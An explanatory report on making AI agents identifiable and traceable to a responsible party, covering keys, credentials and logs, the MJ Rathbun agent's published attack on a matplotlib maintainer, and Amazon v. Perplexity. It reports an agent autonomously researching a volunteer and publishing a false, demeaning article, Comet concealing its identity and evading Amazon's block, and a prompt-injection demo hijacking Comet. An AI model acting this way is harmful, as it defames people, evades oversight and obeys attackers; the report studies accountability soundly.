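# Making AI agents identifiable and traceable to a responsible party

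## What it takes to trace an AI agent to someone responsible

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or buying things, with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model, which produces text in response to text. Developers wrap the model in a program that gives it instructions, passes its answers to tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and feeds the results back to the model until the task is done. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes a system as having more agency the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals are, and the less a human specifies how to achieve them. A program that plans and books a holiday has much more agency than an image classifier.

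People who deal with an agent often cannot tell whose it is. An email or web order has no built-in mark identifying the software that wrote it or the software's owner. Attribution means linking an observed action to the agent that took it, and that agent to a responsible party, the legal person whom a court, regulator or business partner can hold accountable for the action.

Suppose a twelve-person firm that repairs industrial pumps sets up a purchasing agent, running on a model hosted by another company, to keep its storeroom stocked. The agent finds that rubber seals are running low and tries to buy forty. The supplier sells them in boxes of a hundred, cut to order, with no returns. The agent mistakenly orders forty boxes on thirty days' credit, and the supplier cuts 4,000 seals before anyone at the firm opens the confirmation email. Most disputes like this would end with a phone call,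 since the order includes a delivery address. The dispute becomes harder to resolve if the firm denies placing the order.

Several parties are involved in that order. The developer trained the model or, as Chan and colleagues use the term, wrote other parts of the agent, such as the program around the model. The model provider runs the model on its own computers and keeps logs of the agent's calls to it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this company the vendor. One company may fill both roles, as OpenAI does, or a hosting service may run a model that somebody else trained and released. The operator deploys the agent and controls its instructions, tools and accounts. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Here the pump firm is both operator and user. If it had subscribed to a ready-made purchasing service instead, the company selling the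 service would be the operator, the pump firm would be only the user, and the supplier might have a dispute with both. The supplier is the counterparty, meaning the party the agent deals with.

### Four questions that a login used to settle together

When a human buyer logs in to a known account, the login answers several questions at once, which is probably why people treat them as one question. They have to be answered separately for an AI agent.

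| Question | Usual name | A good answer in the parts order |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | Identification | A particular purchasing program, running on a particular model |
| Is the claim genuine? | Authentication | The order really comes from the program whose name it bears |
| What may it do? | Authorisation | It may spend up to $500 an order without asking |
| Who answers for it? | Attribution | The pump firm |

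An AI agent's name alone does little to identify the party responsible for it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an investigation into unlawful network access in which the logs contain an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)". Some user probably sent the agent, but the name doesn't show which one. It would be unreasonable to infer from the name that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ordered the intrusion.

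Authentication shows only that the sender holds the right password or key, so a thief who has stolen the key passes the same check. Authorisation is also separate from traceability. An agent that overspends its $500 limit has exceeded its authority but can still be traceable, and that is when the supplier most needs to trace it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction about research in the field: recent work on delegation, the granting of limited authority to an agent, covers who has permission to act, but tracing who caused an outcome through a chain of agents remains largely an open problem.

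### From action to agent, and from agent to someone who can pay

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity layer for agents in China, gives the most useful definition of accountability for the supplier's position. It requires a reliable path from an agent's action to a "definite legal principal", the person or organisation the agent acts for. The path must also be "due-process-gated", meaning that only a proper legal procedure can reveal the principal's name. Linking the action to the agent and linking the agent to the principal each require separate evidence.

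Suppose the supplier's order form asks only for a company name and a delivery address, which anyone could type. If the pump firm denies placing the order, the supplier has only the text of the order and an IP address that belongs to a cloud company. The order could have come from the firm's agent or from a former employee with a grudge. The supplier knows who the pump firm is but can't prove that the firm's agent placed the order.

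In the opposite case, the same agent has placed eleven earlier orders, each with the same identifier, a number that distinguishes it from other agents, and the order for forty boxes matches. But whoever opened the account used a free email address and has the goods sent to a rented locker. The supplier can recognise this agent, refuse its next order and warn other suppliers. It cannot bill anyone, because there is no binding, which is a recorded link between the identifier and a verified person or organisation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that reputation systems in general have this limit, since a bad reputation deters and informs but does not compensate the party that suffered the loss. The paper applies this argument only to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract. That seems right, because a website that only wants an abusive agent to go away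 can often make do with recognising it.

A binding can also identify the wrong party. According to the same paper, the person identified may be a straw principal, such as a shell company or a contractor paid for the use of their name, fronting for the party actually responsible. Even the right person may be abroad, dead or broke, as Arbel and colleagues point out, and no identity system can fix that.

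Finding the firm does not settle whether it was at fault. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers a harmful action that follows thirty reasoning steps and twelve tool calls, with a developer, an operator, a user and outside tools all contributing. It finds that no part of that chain is obviously responsible, and adds that attackers can create this situation deliberately. The pump firm could blame the developer for a model that misread the box size, or the supplier for a confusing catalogue. The supplier could blame the firm for giving the agent an account that let it spend past its own limit. Courts are used to such arguments, but they can't hear them until there is a defendant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how to allocate liability for harms caused by agents among the open problems for policymakers.

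### Two companies with half the evidence each

If the supplier wants to prove that the pump firm's agent placed the order, much of the evidence probably exists. The supplier's records contain the order, the time it was placed and the internet address it came from. The model provider's logs contain the text of the catalogue page as it reached the model, the model's instruction to put forty boxes in the basket, and the account that pays for the calls.

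Chocron and colleagues formalize the split between what the provider sees and what the affected party sees. They assume that the provider records the input, output, time, session and account for each call, but cannot see the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world. The affected party sees only those actions. So the supplier does not know which provider to ask, and a provider that did receive a complaint would have to find one session among a vast number running at the same hour. Even a successful search ends at an account, which is only as informative as the details the provider collected when somebody opened it.

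Only the operator's own system contains both halves of the trace. After an honest mistake, that may be enough, because the firm can read its own records, see what went wrong and negotiate. But Arbel and colleagues observe that when significant money is at stake, operators have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace to them. A firm that expects a dispute also may not volunteer its records. Chocron and colleagues therefore assume that the operator will not cooperate at all.

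Advocates of traceability concede that human attackers leave the same gap between an incident and the person responsible, and that investigators with legal powers can already follow the trail in individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they argue that each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can generate incidents faster than people can investigate them. Their argument is stronger for small losses, such as a few boxes of seals, because hardly anyone would take a cloud company and a model provider to court over them. Large organisations also face trails split across several organisations, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did in 2026 when an agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into its systems.

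The provider's records may also be missing. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some cloud providers offered business customers model access without logging, and that Google's version kept records for only 72 hours. An operator that runs a downloaded model on its own machines makes no calls to a provider, a case Chocron and colleagues leave out of scope.

### What counts as one agent

One model serves many agents at once, so knowing the model narrows the search very little. A single agent program may run as dozens of copies, and any copy may start sub-agents to take on part of the job. Arbel and colleagues tell a story set in 2030 in which a household lets its assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with a cluster of cheap agents built on a third. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home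 network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheap agents no longer exist, and it isn't obvious how many AI actors took part. Starting a new copy is also vastly easier than stealing a human identity, so anyone who wants to make tracing harder can add more.

The pump firm's agent could do something similar on a small scale, with one sub-agent comparing prices and another filling the basket. *Auditable Agents* describes how records fail when agents delegate like this. Agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. Two years earlier, Chan and colleagues noted that nobody had a method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent.

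The supplier needs only what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to some human principal. It doesn't need to know how many programs had a hand in the order, as long as all of them can be traced to the pump firm. "Thick" identity goes further and sorts AI systems into distinct agents with stable goals of their own. Counting agents becomes important when similar copies work for different people, because one firm could be billed for another's mistake, or when somebody has to shut an agent down and must find every copy. Arbel and colleagues think thick identity will matter more in the end, because people cannot supervise every decision an agent makes and the law will need ways to influence agents directly. That goal is more contested, and their own proposal for it, a type of company that AIs run, still requires identifiable human owners.

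### Keys, signatures, certificates, credentials and logs

Many proposals for repairing the two links use the cryptography that already protects websites. A computer generates two keys together, each a very long number. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. An ordinary computer would take an impossibly long time to work out the private key from the public one.

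Software signs a message by combining it with the private key to produce a short code called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message, so changing "forty boxes" to "four boxes" makes it fail. If the pump firm's agent had signed its order, the supplier could show that whoever held the private key had ordered forty boxes. This is good evidence linking the action to the agent, but it doesn't show who holds the key, since anyone can generate a new pair of keys in a moment and throw it away afterwards.

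A certificate supplies the missing name. It is a statement, signed by a body that others trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Web browsers check one whenever they open a secure connection. A credential is a broader kind of signed statement, in which an issuer vouches for facts about an agent or its operator. A bank might vouch that it has checked the pump firm's registration papers, that a certain key belongs to the firm's purchasing agent, and that the agent may spend up to $500 an order. With that credential attached, the supplier would know whom to bill and would find out before cutting any rubber that the order was over the limit. However, the credential is only as reliable as the bank's checks, and a thief with the private key could place orders in the firm's name.

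A log is a record of what a system did and when. For an agent, it might contain the messages it received, the tools it used and the results. Whoever keeps a log can usually edit or delete it, so a copy held by someone else is stronger evidence in a dispute. Detail also matters. In the case of the seals, the most valuable entry would be the catalogue page exactly as the agent received it, because settling who misread the box size depends on what that page said. If agents do people's errands, however, detailed records of the agents come close to being records of the people, a drawback that Chan and colleagues take seriously.

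### How far the field has got

The cryptography is decades old, but its use for AI agents is recent. The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence on AI risks with an advisory panel from thirty countries. In its second key update, published that November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) examined proposals for verifiable agent identities, identifiers that distinguish individual running copies, and user-set permissions with auditable logs. Most of these proposals came from a handful of papers published in 2024 and 2025. They judged the frameworks to be at an early stage and said it was too soon to tell whether any would be effective or practical at scale. Cost, compatibility with existing systems and resistance to tampering were unresolved. The full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the following February, added little beyond noting that some developers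 were working toward protocols for agents to identify themselves to outside systems.

By August 2026, assessments had become more positive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI researchers from many countries, found that convergence on agent infrastructure was strongest around attribution, increasingly through credentials issued specifically to agents. It also found uneven compliance. Some popular agent systems ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should not visit, and obeying that file requires much less of an operator than registering a key under its legal name. The supplier could reject every order without a credential, but for now it would lose honest customers whose agents have none.

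## The MJ Rathbun agent and its anonymous operator

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, and a maintainer accepts or closes the request. AI tools have made such requests very easy to produce, and volunteers have to read them. The project therefore requires each request to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the code.

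On 10 February a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun opened a request to swap one function for a faster one in three of matplotlib's files. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the account was ten days old and its request included measurements showing a 36% speed-up. Shambaugh had reserved the task as an easy first job for new programmers. He closed the request because the account's website described its owner as an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw is free software that runs an AI agent on a personal computer or rented server. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and both the operator and the agent can edit it.

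By the next day the agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, had published an article of about 1,100 words on its website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it under the closed request. Shambaugh recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent had looked up his past contributions and personal information and used them to argue that he was a hypocrite acting out of ego and fear of competition. Some of the details were false. The agent posted an apology on 11 February and kept offering code to other projects.

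It isn't clear how long the article stayed up. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that the article had been removed, possibly by the agent, its creator or GitHub, but Shambaugh later wrote as if it had remained online after the apology. It persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the article.

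### What Shambaugh could find out

The agent did not hide that it was an AI. Its website described it as a "scientific coding specialist", and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its GitHub profile, a common decoration among OpenClaw users. The name also fits, since Mary J. Rathbun was an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, but none of these details indicated who owned the agent.

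Shambaugh then asked for help working out the agent's habits. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to collect its GitHub activity in a spreadsheet, and Shambaugh extended the data. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was posting, because hardly anyone works for 59 hours without sleep. It is much weaker evidence about who decided to attack Shambaugh, since an operator could have messaged the agent at any point. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but the agent was often replying to other people, so the chart mostly showed when American GitHub users were awake.

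He could not establish who ran the agent, which model it used or what its SOUL.md contained. A GitHub spokesperson told The Register that people may set up a "machine account" with a valid email address if the account holder takes responsibility for the account's actions. GitHub did not say whether the holder must answer inquiries. The Register wrote to the Gmail address linked to the account and had received no reply by publication. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, required only an unverified X account, and OpenClaw required nothing.

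Shambaugh concluded that whoever deployed an agent like this is responsible in theory, but that finding the computer it runs on is impossible in practice. "Impossible" is probably too strong, because GitHub and Google may hold sign-up and connection records that a court could order them to hand over, though a volunteer searching online cannot get them.

So he appealed to the operator directly and offered to let them stay anonymous. To rule out impostors, Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the account could do that, so the check would confirm that he was talking to the operator without revealing who they were.

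### What the operator said

The operator came forward about six days after the article, in an unsigned post on the agent's blog. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator said it switched among models from several companies.

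The operator said they did very little day to day. The agent set its own reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments, and it kept a blog so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages. When it reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the matplotlib request drew complaints, the operator's only advice was "you should act more professional".

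The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. One line of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduced it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding lines make sense only if a "not" is missing.

The operator also released the SOUL.md file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, support free speech, not let humans or AI intimidate it, and not be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added, so the agent may have written them itself.

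Some of this account has outside support. A post on the agent's blog is fairly strong evidence that its writer controlled the agent. The separate accounts were publicly visible, and the 59 hours of activity are consistent with an agent left to run by itself. The isolated machine, the rotation among models, the brief messages and the claim not to have ordered or read the article rest on the operator's word. The agent had published a matching copy of most of SOUL.md and had commented that corrective guidance came only after the incident, but both came from accounts the operator controlled, so they are weak corroboration.

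Although the article attacked him, Shambaugh thought that probably nobody had ordered it. His own estimates were 75% that the agent wrote and published it without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He pointed out that the operator's post had spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe from the agent's posts, which suggests separate writers. He saw evidence against the operator in the anonymity, the six-day wait and a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN that appeared within two hours of the story spreading, though he thought opportunists had probably created the coin.

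Others doubted that the agent had acted alone. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026), published before the operator came forward, argued that software that seems autonomous tends to stop seeming so once people learn what instructions it received. It reasonably asked whether a human had created the account, prompted the code submission or told the agent to react angrily to rejection. It also asked whether Shambaugh was part of an experiment by Anthropic, but that fits badly with the agent's having submitted code to a real project and with the operator's later description of a private hobby.

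The Internet Governance Project wanted researchers to spend less time on autonomy and more on software liability, meaning who should pay when software causes harm. Shambaugh likewise thought that the exact degree of autonomy mattered little to the public. They are right when it comes to tracing the agent, because the same person has to be found whether or not the agent acted on its own. Autonomy matters more once that person is in court, because the law often treats deliberate harm differently from carelessness. Ordering a false attack on a stranger is deliberate, while leaving an agent unsupervised for days is more like carelessness.

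### A known account and an unknown owner

The actions were easy to trace to the agent because the same account submitted the code, replied to the rejection and linked to the article on its own website. Matplotlib's maintainers could recognise the account and refuse its requests, which was all they needed to protect their code. Shambaugh needed more, because blocking the account would not repair his reputation.

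The MJ Rathbun agent was recognizable by its GitHub account, but the account didn't link it to a legal person. GitHub's terms made somebody responsible for the account, but no public record tied it to a verified name. The agent's openness about being an AI didn't help identify its operator either.

The operator does not appear to have given a name since. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. In June 2026, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still listed the deployer and the model as unknown in *Incident 1373*. No lawsuit over the article or action against the operator by GitHub or a model company seems to have become public.

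The agent stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Shambaugh also asked GitHub to keep the account as a record. The agent's profile then announced that it would "cease all activity indefinitely", and the operator was deleting its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Deleting them may have destroyed the only complete record. If no copy survives, it will be very hard to check whether the operator ordered the article.

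The model companies are a poor substitute, partly because the agent used several of them. Agent software can send each step of a job to a different model. Suppose the agent used company A's model to read about Shambaugh, company B's to write the article and company C's to write the apology. Company A would have a record of somebody researching a programmer, which looks harmless. Company B might have the whole article in its logs, but the operator's later reaction would be in company C's. The operator could also have opened each account with different details.

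The split may be incomplete, because agent programs often resend earlier parts of a conversation with each new call, so one company may receive some of what the others handled. Company B's logs could be enough to find the account that paid for the article. But Shambaugh, like the seal supplier, didn't know which company's logs to ask about. He reported that the arrangement left no company with the full picture, but it isn't clear that the operator intended this. The operator may have rotated models to save money or compare them.

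People who objected to AI-generated falsehoods in earlier cases had an obvious company to blame. The Register recalls that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false claims by ChatGPT, and that the radio host Mark Walters did sue. Walters lost. Shambaugh also had someone to hold responsible that same week, when the news site Ars Technica covered his story with quotations that an AI tool had invented. Within days the site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh cited this as an example of accountability working, because readers knew exactly whom to be angry with.

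### Anonymous people also defame

The difficulty of tracing an online account to a responsible person predates AI. Shambaugh would have faced the same obstacles if a person had written the article under a made-up name. He would have had only a GitHub account and an unanswered email address to work from, and might have had to ask a court to unmask the account's owner. Any defamation claim would also have faced the usual argument over which statements were false claims of fact and which were insulting opinions.

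Such attacks take much less effort with an agent. Shambaugh noted that this one researched and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words each, back to back, faster than a person could have. He argued that someone who could once ruin a few lives at a time could reach thousands with a hundred agents. His claim is a forecast, and the evidence so far is one agent that attacked one man and then apologised. But if he is right about how little effort the attacks take, separate court cases could not keep up with them.

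Unlike a person who writes an anonymous attack, an agent's operator may not know about the attack. Shambaugh described people starting OpenClaw agents and returning a week later to see what had happened, and he asked readers who weren't sure whether MJ Rathbun was theirs to check. The threat of a lawsuit can't make operators stop an attack they don't know about, but it could give them a reason to supervise their agents if they expect the agents' actions to be traced back to them.

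Shambaugh already knew that the author was software, which made the 1,100 angry words easier to face than if he had thought they came from an obsessive stranger who might hurt him. He had also removed his personal information from data brokers and had time to publish a reply quickly. He doubted that most future targets would be as well prepared.

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners, which platforms would have to enforce. GitHub could, for example, verify who holds each machine account and disclose the name only under a court order. That would have let him pursue the operator without exposing them to online harassment. It would not have helped if the same article had appeared on a website that lets anyone publish without checks, and an optional agent ID would have the same gap.

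## Amazon v. Perplexity and the shopping agent that did not identify itself

Shambaugh knew that an AI agent had attacked him but couldn't find out whose it was. Amazon had the reverse problem with Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional assistant can look for and buy products inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon knew whose account each order came from, but it couldn't easily tell whether the customer or the assistant was shopping, because Comet presented itself as Google Chrome.

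An earlier Perplexity service, "Buy with Pro", had instead hidden which customers were placing orders. Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that in November 2024 the service placed orders through a small number of Amazon accounts managed by Perplexity. Because Perplexity was the account holder, customers risked trouble with returns. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

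Amazon noticed Comet's assistant in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around the block. His letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply. Amazon sued on 4 November, the day after the deadline, in the federal court in San Francisco. Most of this history comes from Amazon's side, but a case summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray also says that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

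### A label that nobody checks

The label was the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with every page request to identify itself. Chrome's string contains the name Chrome, but also Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari, which refer to other companies' browsers or parts of them.

Educated Guesswork's blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains why new browsers copy the names of popular ones. Many websites search the user-agent string for a familiar name and switch off features if they don't find it, so browser makers copy these names to make pages work. Comet also shares most of its code with Chrome, since both use the open-source project Chromium. The copying was therefore fairly ordinary when Comet came out, but it is harder to excuse after Amazon asked Perplexity to label its agent and gave a reason.

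A website cannot verify a browser's user-agent string. The browser's maker chooses the text, and anyone with a little programming knowledge can change it. In the terms used for the parts order, the string provides identification without authentication. A thief's software can identify itself as Chrome, and a badly behaved program from another company can identify itself as Comet and get Perplexity blamed. Cryptographically signed requests would let a website check the claim, but the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity was not about them.

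Amazon would have learned little even from an accurate user-agent string. People also use Comet to browse by hand, so the name "Comet" alone wouldn't have shown that the assistant was acting. To show that, Perplexity would have had to change the string whenever the assistant took over. The customer's account, with its payment card and delivery address, gave Amazon a much better way to find out who was responsible for an order.

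### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity under anti-hacking laws, not for using a false label as such. It relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. Victims can sue under the federal act if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint as arguing that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful.

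On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a court order meant to hold until the case is decided. It barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of the store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's summary, says she reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that customers' permission to enter their accounts made no difference. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

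On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out. Its reasoning depends on how Comet works, which it took largely from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF is a digital civil-liberties group, and it wrote the brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations. The brief divides Comet into three parts:

- The browser runs on the customer's computer. It asks Amazon for pages, displays them and stores the customer's login details.
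- The assistant runs inside the browser. It reads the page on the screen and can send information about it to Perplexity.
- Perplexity's AI systems run on the company's own servers. They work out the next step and send instructions back to the assistant.

Only the browser communicates with Amazon. If a customer asks for a cheap kettle, the assistant takes a screenshot of the search results and sends it to Perplexity, whose servers might reply with an instruction to open the third result. The customer's browser then requests that page from Amazon, just as it would after a click.

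The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The court concluded that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That alone doesn't clear Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, so the court still had to decide who had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. It decided that the customer had, because access means entering a computer system and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entry (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

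California's law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data. Amazon lost on that claim too, because the court again found that the person who caused the access was the customer.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures gathered people's social media accounts onto one page and, with their permission, used their Facebook accounts to send promotions. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. This seems very similar to Comet, but the judges in 2026 observed that the earlier case was mostly about authorisation and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook. They also saw a technical difference, because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook directly.

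The court was also worried that customers might be committing a crime if letting an assistant shop on Amazon counted as hacking. Under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but Cooley reports that the court considered this argument abstract. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade the court either.

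### Who answers for the assistant

The ruling covers only who "accesses" Amazon under two anti-hacking laws, and it is based on the evidence at an early stage of the case. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and trespass. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

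If the pump firm had bought its seals through an assistant like Comet's, the court's reasoning would treat the firm, not Perplexity, as the visitor to the supplier's website. The ruling does not settle whether the firm must pay for all 4,000 seals, which is a question of contract law. Nor does it settle whether the firm could recover some of the money from Perplexity, which might depend on negligence or on the terms the firm accepted when it installed the browser.

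A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law in 2022. Later that year, the lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. But Amazon's terms most clearly bind its customers, whom it has obvious reasons not to sue.

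Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks how much a software company can do for its users before the law treats the company as the one acting. He compares Comet with two older cases. In the first, a cable company let subscribers record video on equipment it ran, and a court held that the subscribers made the recordings because they pressed the button. In the second, a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves, and RMG stayed involved by routing their requests through its own IP addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block.

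Perplexity falls between the two. Its customers start each task, but its servers choose the steps, and according to Amazon, it rewrote Comet to evade a block. Goldman thinks the ruling encourages courts to look closely at what a provider does, and that a provider who crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line" will become the legal actor. The court hinted at where that line might be. Cooley writes that the result could be different if the company had more control or if its servers communicated directly with the website's.

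That makes responsibility depend on engineering choices that a customer would hardly notice. Many agents run in a browser on the provider's own computers, so the customer can close the laptop while the agent works. Such an agent could buy the same kettle from the same account on the same instructions, but the provider's machine would contact Amazon. Developers who want to avoid liability now have a reason to route everything through the customer's machine. If that works, it moves the legal risk to customers, who probably understand the least about what the agent is doing.

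On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, and no further ruling there seems to be public.

### Why an agent might keep quiet

Amazon argued in a public statement that apps that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. It compared Comet to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines.

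A shop that can't recognise agents will struggle to deal with failures specific to them. The best example is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material an AI model reads. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, which makes a rival browser. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and instructions planted there made it give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. A similar attack could make an assistant order goods for a thief. If Amazon knew an assistant had placed an order, it could ask the customer to confirm any delivery to a new address.

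*Educated Guesswork* doubts that this explains the lawsuit, because every browser has security flaws and there are easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers. Automated visitors can also overload a website, and a site that can tell them apart can slow them down. But the costs in Kaba's letter were for tracing and blocking Comet, and he did not complain about load on Amazon's servers.

In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said Amazon was more interested in "serving you ads, sponsored results", and in steering people's purchases. Sellers pay Amazon for prominent places in its search results, and an assistant can skip those listings. EFF points out that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products on Amazon. Comet can compare Amazon's prices with those of other shops. If Comet had to identify itself, Amazon could decide whether its customers may use a competitor's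 product.

Amazon's treatment of other companies suggests that this fear is reasonable. According to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, Amazon changed its robots.txt file in August 2025 to turn away automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The file works only on software that checks it for its own name and obeys, so Amazon's rule kept out the visitors that identified themselves honestly. Some of them may have been collecting data rather than shopping. Amazon's chief executive has said that the company expects to find ways to partner with outside agents, so an agent that identifies itself might get a deal instead of a ban. But a deal could come with a fee, and a small developer would have little bargaining power.

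EFF's brief illustrates the potential cost of exclusion with an estimate that travellers paid an extra $7.3 billion a year when airlines such as Southwest undermined fare-comparison services. The brief is an advocate's and the estimate concerns a different industry, but comparison tools do need access to the shops they compare.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, was more concerned about journalists and researchers. It joined the American Civil Liberties Union in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let any platform turn unwelcome research into a possible crime by sending a letter. The brief cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had stalled, changed direction or ended. Over half of those interviewed cited fear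 of a lawsuit. ProPublica once used software that imitated an ordinary shopper to test how Amazon ranks prices. A label on such software could let a company recognise the test and show it better results.

These are good arguments against treating an unlabelled agent as a hacker, but they are a weaker defence of a large company that keeps its shopping agent disguised after a shop has asked about it. The objection to identification is also much stronger against Amazon than against most sellers. The seal supplier has no assistant of its own to protect and would welcome the pump firm's order. It would only want to know that software had placed it, so that it could ring someone before cutting 4,000 seals.

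## Makers' marks and trademark law

Amazon couldn't rely on the name in Comet's user-agent string because anyone can type a name. Anyone can also stamp a name on a loaf of bread or a silver spoon, yet for centuries such marks have led buyers and officials back to the makers. The marks worked largely because of inspectors, records of who owned each mark, punishments for copying and, eventually, rules about who pays when a product does harm.

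### Bread and silver

In medieval England, bakers sold loaves at fixed prices of a farthing, a halfpenny or a penny, and the law required each loaf to get smaller as wheat became more expensive (Ross, 1956, *The Assize of Bread*). A farthing loaf of fine white bread weighed half as much when wheat cost two shillings a quarter (a measure of grain) as when it cost one. Customers must have found it hard to tell a lawful small loaf from a fraudulent one, especially when the correct weight changed often. Southampton's officials changed it six times in less than a year in 1482 and 1483.

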